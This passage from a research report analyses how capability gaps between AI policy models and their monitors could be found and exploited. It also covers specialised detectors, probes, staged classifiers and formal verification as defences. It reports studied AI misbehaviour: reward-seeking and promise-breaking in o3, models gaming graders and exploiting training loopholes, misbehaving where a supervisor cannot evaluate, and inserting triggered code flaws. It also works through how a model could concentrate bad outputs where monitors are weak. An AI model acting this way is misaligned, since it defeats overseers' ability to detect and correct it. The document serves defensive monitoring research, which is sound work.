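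### Searching for weak spots automatically

Both approaches above require someone to choose the domains. *SkillEval* (2026) instead sorts 9,523 questions from several benchmarks into 100 groups according to the skills they need. A group can include questions from different subjects. The quadratic formula group has 451 questions, mostly from a mathematics benchmark, but including 20 from a set of graduate-level science questions. *SkillEval* then scores each model's mastery of each skill from 0 to 1.

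The scores can show how skills combine. One question about people trading books requires a model to follow a sequence of events and track who owns what. Models that had mastered both skills solved it 74% of the time, while those with only one solved it 22% to 33% of the time. Another question can be solved with either of two skills. Models with only the first skill solved it 97% of the time, those with only the second 42%, and those with neither 12%. These two examples were selected, so they illustrate the method but are weak evidence that it works.

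Reviewing encryption code is probably more like the book-trading question, because a monitor has to both follow the program and know what makes a cipher weak. A monitor without that knowledge could do well on a general test of code review and still fail here.

To apply the method to a monitor, a developer would replace the questions with labeled good and bad outputs and record which ones the monitor judged correctly. SkillEval averages 95 questions per skill. That is enough to tell a 70% detection rate from a 90% one in a single group, but not quite enough after correcting for testing 100 groups. The developer could use the search to find groups where the monitor seems weak and then test those groups on new cases, which would also avoid mistaking chance errors for a weakness.

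Another approach is to generate new test items. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) starts with simple requests and adds features that make them harder, to find where a model begins to fail. It does this separately for each category and does not yet combine the results. The method could supply hard cases in a domain where few exist, but someone has to confirm that each generated "bad" output is bad, which in cryptography may take an expert.

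### What a profile can still miss

A search for weak domains can only sort or extend the cases it starts with. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) cites an unnamed security firm, which reported that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found were missed by all the other frontier models it tested. A test set built from bugs those other models had found would contain none of these. A monitor could score perfectly on it and still miss a sixth of the bugs the policy model can find.

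A test can omit conditions as well as subjects. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to add flaws to code only in an unusual situation. The company's audit missed this behavior because neither the audit nor ordinary use had produced that situation. The monitor did catch the behavior when it occurred, so the exercise is a reason to be cautious about relying on tests and a reason to use monitoring.

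A test may also fail to reveal a skill that a model has. If that model is the policy model, the local gap looks smaller than it is. This can happen when a test has become too easy. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, ExploitBench is now essentially saturated, while Mythos 5.2 solved only 341 of 869 problems on ExploitGym. Two strong models could therefore look equal on ExploitBench and very different on ExploitGym. A model may also behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected this more often than earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

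A test that underrates the monitor makes the gap between it and the policy model look too large, which wastes money but is less dangerous than making the gap look too small. That can happen when a developer tests the monitor under better conditions than it will have in use. Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 published vulnerabilities its models could rediscover. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, a gap of about 119 Elo. But Opus 5.5 had its safeguards disabled, and a monitor with safeguards on might refuse some of the same work, which would widen the gap. A developer should measure the policy model at its best, with safeguards off and plenty of time, and the monitor exactly as it will run.

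Even a good profile soon becomes outdated. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and a risk report every three to six months. The August 2026 risk report covered events up to July 15, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 eighteen days after publishing the report. Mythos 5.2 followed in November and roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in searches for vulnerabilities at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

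When only the policy model changes, the developer doesn't have to measure the monitor's own abilities again, but does have to measure its detection rate on the new model's outputs, since stronger models tend to make mistakes that are harder to spot. A test set made from the old model's outputs would probably overstate that rate.

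## Whether a policy model could find and use the gap

Even a careful developer may miss some of the domains in which its monitor is weak. How much that matters depends on whether the policy model's bad outputs end up in those domains more often than they would by chance. Four things have to be true for that to happen:

1. The policy model's work has to reach the weak domain. A coding agent that only edits web pages will rarely touch a cipher.
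2. The model has to be able to do something harmful there. An agent with permission to change encryption code can weaken it, but a model that only answers exam questions about ciphers can't.
3. Bad behavior has to gather in the weak domain, either because the model works out where its monitor is weak or because training favors whatever the monitor misses.
4. The model has to be inclined to misbehave. An honest model with a perfect map of its monitor's weaknesses would do nothing with it.

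A developer can check the model's tasks and permissions directly. It is much harder to find out whether bad behavior would be concentrated in the domain where the monitor is weak, or whether the model is inclined to misbehave at all.

### A model that reasons about its monitor

To use the gap deliberately, the policy model would need a fairly good idea of both its own skill and its monitor's. It could probably judge its own skill more easily, since it can attempt a task and often see whether the result works, but it would have to infer the monitor's.

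Two results give indirect evidence of how well a policy model could find the gap. The ADeLe classifiers show that a model's weak points are fairly predictable, but each classifier was trained on that model's results on thousands of questions, which a policy model wouldn't normally have for its monitor. The language models that Wang, Jiao and colleagues tested were poor at recognizing which exam questions people find hard, but a model might be better at predicting what another model finds hard.

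There is also some evidence that models can tell strict checks from weak ones. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represented training environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit. This difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of its grader (the automated process that scores its work), its behavior changed and it earned less reward. This doesn't show that the model compares its skills with a monitor's, subject by subject, but telling strict checks from weak ones would be part of doing so. But Højmark and colleagues also note that the written reasoning of current frontier models shows them misjudging whether a grader is present and what it rewards.

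The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, accepts that stronger models can do more reasoning without writing it down, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. He still thinks that making monitors proportionally stronger can help catch specific kinds of misbehavior, such as tampering with a test. But proportional strengthening would leave the domain residuals unchanged.

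### Selection without a plan

Bad behavior can also become concentrated in a domain where the monitor is weak, even if no model plans it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more common. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, calls this a behavioral selection process. In its example, if grabbing trash earns a reward, training strengthens whatever circuits led the model to grab it.

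Now suppose that a monitor reads the attempts and training discards those it flags. Take the monitor from the earlier example, which catches 10% of bad outputs in cryptography and 95% elsewhere, and assume that each bad output it misses leads to one like it in the next round:

| | Bad outputs in cryptography | Bad outputs elsewhere | Share in cryptography | Overall detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
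| Start | 20 | 980 | 2% | 93.3% |
| After one round | 18 | 49 | 27% | 72.2% |
| After two rounds | 16 | 2 | 87% | 21.2% |
| After three rounds | 15 | 0.1 | 99% | 10.7% |

The monitor's detection rate collapses even though the monitor hasn't changed. The filtering removes over 98% of the bad outputs, but about 13 still get through. The number of flags falls from 933 to fewer than 2, so a developer who watched only the flags would think the problem had almost disappeared.

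The bad outputs in cryptography shrink slowly here because cheating earns nothing extra. If an undetected bad output scores well enough to leave *m* times as many copies as a good one, and $D_d$ is the monitor's detection rate in domain *d*, each round multiplies the ratio of bad to good outputs in that domain by

$$m\,(1 - D_d)$$

This ignores false alarms. With *m* at 1.5, each round multiplies the ratio by 0.075 in most domains but by 1.35 in cryptography, where the ratio would be about 20 times as high after ten rounds. Bad behavior grows wherever the detection rate is below 1 − 1/*m*, which is 33% here.

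Experiments support the general mechanism. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) describes four training environments with built-in loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn that penalties can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect, so a monitor that is useful early in training may miss cheating later.

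Their remedy is to let the model learn from the flagged attempts, but confine that learning to a separate set of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), which they delete after training. This could also remove cheating that the monitor missed, perhaps because the flagged and missed cheating depended on the same habit. So far they have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

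Selection can continue after training, when a company keeps the agents that pass review and replaces the others. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models this as a population of copies that share one policy and face the same conditions at once. Having many copies therefore doesn't spread the risk, because if they all do something unrewarded, the whole line dies out. A version that misbehaved everywhere would soon be replaced, but one that misbehaved only in cryptography could keep passing review.

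Most of this evidence is about kinds of cheating that a monitor misses, not subjects that it understands poorly. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yang and colleagues that comes closer to testing a weak domain. When a weak model supervised a stronger one, the stronger model appeared to behave as its supervisor expected but misbehaved in areas that the supervisor couldn't evaluate, and the effect grew with the capability gap. This doesn't show that the model picked those areas because its supervisor was weak there, since supervision may simply have failed to correct it.

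### Reward-seeking during training

Training could also produce what Højmark and colleagues call a reward-seeking model, which represents whatever grades its work and adjusts its behavior to what it thinks will score well. They count a monitor in deployment as a grader, so training could unintentionally produce a model that might reason deliberately about what its monitor will accept.

A reward-seeker is hard to recognize because it behaves exactly as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards that behavior. Højmark and colleagues separated the two motives by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred the opposite. For the other copy, the researchers swapped the preferences. If $R_1$ is how often a model uses the style when it believes the grader wants it,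 and $R_2$ how often when it believes the grader wants the opposite, the grader's influence is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

They used this difference in log-odds because a rate that is already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

The experiment tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew as training went on. The results changed much less when the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

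Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. In the documents, OpenAI's leadership always wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. These are the shares of cases in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader wants honesty | Grader wants the task finished | Difference in log-odds |
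|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 24% | 40% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 9% | 87% | 4.2 |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so reading that the grader favored finishing the task changed little. The model became much more honest when it read that the grader favored honesty. A second test, in which the model had to decide whether to falsify reports, showed a similar difference.

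Even in o3, the trend was clear on only two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model. This is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has the effect, but it is very weak evidence against the o3 result because it was one person's course project on a different model.

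Theoretical work gives reasons to expect reward-seeking to become more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. Suppose a model takes 10,000 training steps spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. Training can reinforce a trick that works on only one kind of task about 100 times, but pleasing the grader up to 10,000 times. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking prevail even if it starts out very rare.

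Outside these experiments, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program. It calls this misalignment "somewhat incoherent", which suggests today's models don't consistently pursue a high score.

If a monitor with uneven skills graded a reward-seeking model, the model would have a reason to do good work wherever the monitor could tell good work from bad. Elsewhere, it would only have to make the work look right. In their summary of the study *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues make the general point that an imperfect grader lets a model pursue what looks correct over what is correct.

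But their documents changed what the models believed about the grader's preferences, not about its skills. Neither this study nor the work of Hu, Yang, Coffey and their colleagues shows a model choosing a domain because its monitor was weak there.

The same method could test whether a model would use a gap deliberately. One copy of the model could learn from documents that its monitor is weak in cryptography and strong in databases, and a second copy could learn the reverse. If each copy's bad outputs shifted toward the subject where it believed its monitor was weaker, that would be good evidence that models can use a gap deliberately. If they didn't shift, deliberate use would look much less likely, at least for that model.

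### Obstacles to using the gap

A policy model may not know which monitor it faces. OpenAI, for example, runs several different ones. A model that wrongly assumed its monitor was weak in cryptography could move its bad behavior into the domain where that monitor was strongest. This uncertainty is a serious obstacle to exploiting the gap deliberately, but selection can favor behavior that exploits it even if the model knows nothing about its monitor, as long as the weakness is the same in training and in use. A developer could therefore make selection less dangerous by keeping the deployed monitor out of training, provided the training monitor isn't weak in the same domains.

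Searching for weak spots is also risky for a deployed model. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad outputs in 19 domains and 10% in the twentieth. A model that tried one bad output in each domain would trigger about 18 flags, which should get it withdrawn if anyone reads them. During training, though, a flag only lowers the score of one attempt, and the model makes a great many attempts. The risk of being caught is therefore a strong objection to the idea that a deployed model would find the gap by experimenting, but a weak objection to the idea that training would select for behavior that exploits it.

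Knowing about a monitor may not be enough to deter a model, either. Coffey and colleagues had language models negotiate the sale of a used car with a failing transmission, which only the seller knew about. Sellers changed their behavior when the researchers warned them that a monitor might read their reasoning and messages, but they didn't entirely stop concealing the fault. The sellers had instructions to hide it, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a model would do on its own initiative.

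The best objection to the selection route is that most tasks never enter a critical domain. If a model makes a million attempts in training, one in 1,000 involves cryptography, and the model does something harmful in one of every 10,000 of those, there is only about a 10% chance that a harmful act ever occurs for training to reward.

Training may even make a rare act rarer. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a game in which a key usually works but a hammer is sometimes the better choice. Training closed 74% to 95% of the gap between the models' results and the best possible results when the models saw switching succeed. When switching was rare, training kept rewarding the key and cut the models' small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half.

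However, a bad habit could start in common tasks and then carry over to cryptography. Training can reinforce the habit even if it doesn't cause the success being rewarded. Suppose half of a model's programs work, and it skipped a safety check in 60% of the working ones and 40% of the others. If the model learns to imitate only the working programs, the share with a skipped check rises from 50% to 60%, even if skipping the check didn't help any of them work.

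*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this mechanism by training a model on school mathematics and tracking 15 features of its internal activity. The researchers left the early part of the network unchanged, so these features could change only if the model wrote different text. Features that initially went with correct answers generally became stronger, and those that went with wrong answers generally became weaker. Most of this change happened in the first five of 20 updates. The researchers didn't identify what the features represented, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show a harmful habit spreading.

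How far such habits spread seems to depend on whether a model treats a task as graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude in the worst environments it could find. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks in general, but it was no worse than the ordinary version at refusing harmful requests from users unless Anthropic told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. Cheating learned in everyday programming might therefore carry over to a rare cryptographic task if the model treats its monitor as another grader, but it probably wouldn't if the model treats the task as ordinary work.

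## Detectors specialised for one domain

A developer who finds that a monitor is weak in cryptography could add a specialised detector instead of replacing the monitor with a better model. The detector is a classifier or small model built to recognise one kind of bad output, and it can be useless at everything else. In the earlier formula, adding it raises the monitoring system's domain residual without raising its general capability.

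### Fine-tuning a small model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OwlSight*, fine-tuned an open model with 4 billion parameters to monitor the written reasoning of other models. Each training example contained a description of the behavior to look for, the task, the reasoning and a yes-or-no label. They made 17,812 examples from 8,796 pieces of reasoning by pairing some pieces with more than one description.

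OwlSight converts the model's internal state after the last word into a probability that the description applies, instead of writing an answer. It cuts long reasoning into overlapping windows, scores each one and averages the two highest scores.

Some of the labels came from checking the task's outcome. Where the outcome wasn't enough to decide the label, language models labeled the reasoning and people audited the labels. A detector trained this way may miss what the labelers missed, which would be a serious problem in a domain that few models or people understand.

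The researchers tested OwlSight on 11 categories of behavior, with descriptions at two levels of detail. A specific description might be that a hint from an authority pushed the model towards answer B, and a general one that the model gave in to outside pressure. The score is the detection rate multiplied by the share of good outputs the monitor passes, times 100. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, one that guesses by coin toss scores 25, and one that is right 83% of the time on both good and bad outputs scores 69.

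| Monitor | Specific descriptions | General descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| OwlSight | 69.57 | 66.80 |
| Best general model, Qwen3.8-Flash | 68.25 | 55.09 |
| Best guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 48.79 | 40.78 |

OwlSight's lead over guard models, which are built to block harmful content, is less impressive than it looks, because most of them check for a fixed list of harms and several scored zero in categories outside that list. Qwen3.8-Flash is a fairer comparison. It nearly matched OwlSight when the description was specific, so fine-tuning helped mainly when the monitor had to infer what a general description covered.

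OwlSight's performance is also uneven. With general descriptions, it scored 66 at spotting sabotage, while the general model Grok 4.6 scored 98. With specific descriptions, it scored 18 at spotting reward hacking (cheating to get a high score), which is worse than chance.

### Training a classifier on text

A text classifier is often a fine-tuned language model too, but it answers one fixed question, such as whether a conversation gives dangerous help with biological weapons. To train one, Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a written account of what is and isn't allowed in the subject, and uses language models to generate training examples of both.

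*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions of a detector that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The oldest used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. Its replacement reads the answer together with the request, since an answer can look harmless out of context. It checks the text in batches while the model is still writing, so it can stop an answer partway through.

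Anthropic paid people to attack both versions. They found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts on the old version and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, about half the rate. With so few failures, the difference could be due to chance. The new version also cost 50% more to run.

### Training a probe on activations

As a language model reads or writes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text. The simplest sort, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

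$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here *x* is the list of activations, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The policy model has already computed *x*, so a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

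Training is less simple than the formula because each label applies to a whole conversation, while the probe must score every token. Suppose two conversations start with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the places where the probe was most confident of harm, and averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger it. Their probe almost matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 at catching attacks, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

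A probe might help with a local gap. If a coding agent recognises that a cipher is weak, its activations may reflect this, and the probe could detect it even if every available monitor would miss the weakness in the code. So far this is only a possibility, because the published tests mostly involve users asking for harmful help, which a separate monitor can usually recognise too.

The way a probe combines its scores matters a great deal. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model with instructions to do the same job:

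| Test set | Simple probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks within very long inputs missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

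The simple probe averages its scores over the whole input. The long inputs had more than 900,000 tokens on average, so a short harmful request hardly changed the average score. The improved probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It was trained only on short inputs, which is useful because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

### One bad output in 10,000

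False alarm rates of around 1% look low in a table. Whether they are low enough depends on how rare bad outputs are.

Suppose one output in 10,000 is bad, and a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. Out of a million outputs, 100 are bad and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 good outputs, or 9,999. That is about 105 false alarms for each true one. In general, if *π* is the share of outputs that are bad, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate, the number of false alarms per true one is

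$$\frac{F\,(1 - \pi)}{D\,\pi}$$

Catching more of the bad changes barely helps, because even a detector that caught all 100 would raise 100 false alarms for each true one. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would lower the ratio of false to true alarms to about 10.5. At a company with 100,000 pull requests a day, the original detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms daily, with around ten bad changes to find among them.

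If a false alarm means refusing a customer or calling in a programmer, nobody could run this detector on all of their traffic. But it could still be used to choose which outputs to check more closely.

### A cheap first stage and a stronger second

In staged detection, a detector that uses little compute screens everything and passes what it flags to a stronger one, which makes the final decision. Anthropic points out that the first stage can have more false alarms because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

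The next table uses the same million outputs. The second stage has a 95% detection rate and, except in the last row, a 1% false alarm rate on the outputs it reads:

| Arrangement | Bad outputs caught | False alarms | False alarms per true one | Outputs the second stage reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector (95%, 1%) | 95 | 9,999 | 105 | – |
| Strict first stage (95%, 1%) | 90 | 100 | 1.1 | 10,094 |
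| Looser first stage (99%, 5%) | 94 | 500 | 5.3 | 50,094 |
| Looser first stage, with a second stage that wrongly flags 10% | 94 | 5,000 | 53 | 50,094 |

The looser first stage recovers nearly all the lost detection but gives the second stage five times as much work. The last row is probably more realistic than the two above it, because a harmless output that the first stage wrongly flags is likely to be confusing, such as a security lesson that resembles an attack, and the second stage may wrongly flag it too.

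Staging also saves money. In Cunningham and colleagues' first staged system, a small language model read everything and passed about 10% of it to a second model three times its size. If the second model costs 1 unit per output, the system costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. They then replaced the first model with a probe, which is nearly free and passed on about 5.5% of real traffic. This cut the cost to about 0.055 units, which is the eightfold saving they report. Together with faster software and newer models, staging made the final system about 40 times cheaper than the single classifier.

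The final system would have refused 0.05% of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. If one request in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, there would be four false alarms for each true one. Attackers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's failure rate, they would have found about four, with a roughly 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence that the system reduces cost is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves security.

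In Kramár and colleagues' slightly different arrangement, the probe decides clear positives and clear negatives, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides only the uncertain cases. Consulting Flash on about 8% of inputs gave fewer weighted errors than using the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

A second stage can't catch a bad output that the first stage doesn't flag. If the first stage catches only 10% of bad outputs in cryptography, the whole system catches at most 10% of them, however good the second stage is at cryptography. A developer who adds a stronger model to a staged system therefore also has to check the first stage's detection rate in each critical domain.

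### The same design in two domains

OpenAI uses the same two-stage design to monitor conversations about biology and cybersecurity. The first stage decides whether a conversation concerns either subject, and the second is a reasoning model that judges how dangerous it is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the system caught 94.8% of the high-risk test cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, so its miss rate was almost four times as high in cybersecurity. The test cases are deliberately hard, and one set may be harder than the other. The card gives no false alarm rates with these figures.

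Other evidence suggests that cybersecurity is the harder subject. In every round of its testing, the UK AI Security Institute found ways around GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards that worked across many requests, and it often found them within hours. Anthropic's list of its classifiers with the lowest false alarm rates, as of September 2026, includes biology but not cybersecurity. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave its cyber classifiers a wider safety margin and accepted that they would block some harmless work.

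Kramár and colleagues give the plausible explanation that requests for cyberattacks closely resemble ordinary defensive work and even ordinary programming. A weakened cipher in a code change would be even harder to tell from good code, because nobody has to ask for anything harmful.

The safeguards have since improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private testing companies looked for ways around that model's safeguards and found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

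### Too few real examples

If one output in 10,000 is bad, a developer would have to search 10 million outputs to collect 1,000 real cases, and would need a way to recognize them. Some of the most worrying behavior may never have happened.

Developers usually fill gaps in real data by writing or generating examples. OpenAI tests its monitor partly on synthetic cases of behavior it hasn't seen in real use. But synthetic cases can be easier than real ones. In OpenAI's tests of whether its models respond safely to cyber requests, GPT-5.5 scored 97.5% on synthetic data and 92.8% on data from real use. Those scores measure a policy model's refusals, not a detector's accuracy, but a detector trained and tested on synthetic cases could similarly seem better than it is.

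In cryptography, a developer could deliberately weaken sound schemes, as CryptanalysisBench does. The label is then correct by construction, provided the change really weakens the scheme. But the detector might learn to recognize only the kinds of weakness its developer thought of.

A shortage of examples may be less of an obstacle than a lack of variety among them. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of their data and found that using more didn't help.

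### Unfamiliar cases and unnamed domains

Specialized detectors often do worse on cases unlike their training data. Yan and colleagues tested OwlSight on reasoning from two models that had contributed nothing to its training. With specific descriptions, it scored 76 at recognizing when GLM-5.3-Flash was using a particular skill, while two general models scored 22. But it scored 15 at checking whether GLM-5.3-Flash was following instructions, where one of those general models scored 36. When they rewrote the original reasoning to make the relevant clues less explicit, one of OwlSight's averages fell from 69.57 to 63.47 and the other from 66.80 to 56.35.

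The improved Gemini probe had a similar weakness. It matched Gemini 2.5 Flash on short attacks but missed twice as many disguised attacks. A general model has been trained on far more kinds of text, which is a good reason to send it the cases where the detector is uncertain. This won't correct errors the detector makes with high confidence, because those cases aren't sent on.

OpenAI trains separate probes for each policy model because activation patterns differ between models. A developer who releases a new policy model without retraining the probe has no reason to trust the old detection rate.

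Somebody also has to decide which domains get a detector. OpenAI's misuse system covers biological and chemical risks and cybersecurity, so its first stage isn't designed to pass on a subtly falsified economic analysis to the next stage. A specialized detector therefore works best as an addition to a general monitor. For Astra, OpenAI also runs a separate monitor for misaligned behavior over nearly all of the model's tool use, whatever the subject.

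OwlSight partly addresses this problem because a developer can describe a new target in words without retraining the detector. But the researchers tested it on the same 11 categories they used in training. The results are good evidence that it can follow a new description of a familiar problem, but weak evidence that it could detect an unfamiliar one, such as flawed ciphers, from a description.

### Whether training a detector teaches the dangerous skill

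To build a detector for weak ciphers or malicious code, a developer needs a large collection of examples. A language model fine-tuned on that collection might become better at breaking ciphers or writing attacks, and the collection would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

How serious this is depends on the detector. A probe is only a list of weights that produces a score, and training it doesn't change the policy model, so that model learns nothing from it. A fine-tuned classifier also produces only a score, but training changes the language model inside it, and someone with a copy might be able to make that model write text again.

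One reply is that labelling examples "bad" teaches a model which ones are dangerous without explaining how to make them. This is convincing for crude cases but less so for subtle ones, because a detector that could find the false step in KINDI's security proof would have much of the knowledge an attacker needs. A developer could measure the effect of the training by giving the model the same attack tests before and after it.

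A better reply is that the policy model already has the skill, or there would be no local gap to close. Giving a monitor similar skill adds little danger if the developer guards it as carefully as the policy model. The risk is greater if the developer publishes the detector, or if it is small enough to copy easily and run on cheap hardware.

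## Tools that check work without matching its author's skill

A specialised detector still has to recognize a bad output. A tool can sometimes remove that need by letting the monitor apply a test it trusts instead of having to understand the output. The 20-line program that beat nine models at spotting leaked data worked this way, as did running the attack on HAWK to see whether it recovered a key. Such a tool doesn't shrink the local gap, but it weakens the argument's second premise, that a monitor's detection rate in a domain depends on its skill there.

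### One code change and four kinds of tool

The coding agent in the earlier example cuts AES from 10 rounds to 6 to make a program faster. Suppose the program encrypts files and the agent also introduces a buffer overflow, so the program writes past the end of the memory set aside for the data when a file's length is an exact multiple of 4,096 bytes.

The simplest tool is a test that runs the program. It might encrypt a few sample files, decrypt them and confirm that they haven't changed. This test would miss the missing rounds, because the program also decrypts with six rounds, and it would catch the overflow only if a sample had an affected length. A test that compared the program's encrypted output with published AES examples would detect the missing rounds immediately.

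A fuzzer runs the program on huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes and memory errors. If a fraction *q* of inputs triggers a fault, the chance that *n* independent inputs reveal it is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

One length in 4,096 triggers the overflow, so 1,000 files of random length would have a 22% chance of finding it, and 10,000 files would have a 91% chance. Random files would never reveal the missing rounds, because a weak cipher doesn't crash. Still, random testing can expose faults in software far beyond the tester's own ability. Claude wrote a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. In tests cited by Regehr (2026) in *claude c compiler*, it mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one random generator and 5 of 101 from another.

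Static analysis examines code without running it, usually by applying a list of rules. It could spot the overflow whatever the sample files looked like, and the missing rounds if somebody had written a rule that this version of AES needs ten rounds. Static analysis tends to raise many false alarms, while fuzzers often cover only narrow classes of fault, according to *OpenAnt* (2026).

A machine-checked proof establishes that a program has some property for every input the proof covers. Somebody states the property in a formal language, a person or a model writes the proof, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step. The changed program sometimes goes outside its memory, so nobody could prove that it always stays within it. A monitor that required such a proof would reject this change, along with any good change for which nobody had found a proof. But once the agent had fixed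 the overflow, the proof would succeed with the program still using six rounds, and so would a proof that decrypting a file always returns the original.

So all four tools can find the overflow without any knowledge of cryptography, but they can find the missing rounds only if somebody supplies the correct output, rule or property.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Until recently, machine-checked proofs took too much work for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

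The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data into a library. Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into a formal property: for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code). Claude wrote the proofs, and the checker for the Rocq language confirmed them for 239 of these test programs. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof.

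The project also found hundreds of bugs, some of which ordinary testing had missed for years. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. A proof has to cover such a case, which a fuzzer would be unlikely to try.

The comparison with seL4 makes the new project look stronger than it is, because the seL4 proof established that the kernel does what its specification requires, not just that it doesn't crash. The encryption program with six rounds could have passed the new project's check, since it exits normally. The new proofs also cover only single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, in a mathematical model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. Most phones and servers use other processors, so the proofs don't directly cover the compiled programs that run on them. Claude also couldn't prove some of the targets.

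Even so, this is good evidence that cost is becoming less of an obstacle. In another example, Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500. The same job had previously taken three specialists five months.

### AI judges with search and code execution

A monitor can also use tools while it forms its own judgment. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Findeis, Weers and colleagues gave AI judges web search and code execution. In one test, a judge chose between two long factual answers, one of which contained errors the researchers had added. The search tool split each answer into separate facts and looked each one up.

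With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the right answer 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. With a more detailed prompt, which included telling it to write its own answer for comparison, it scored 78% without tools and 80% with them. Better instructions alone therefore produced most of the improvement that tools gave the simple judge. Across all the tests, which included mathematics and code, tools helped in many cases but not all. An ordinary code-execution tool transferred poorly to mathematics in early trials, so the researchers built a separate one.

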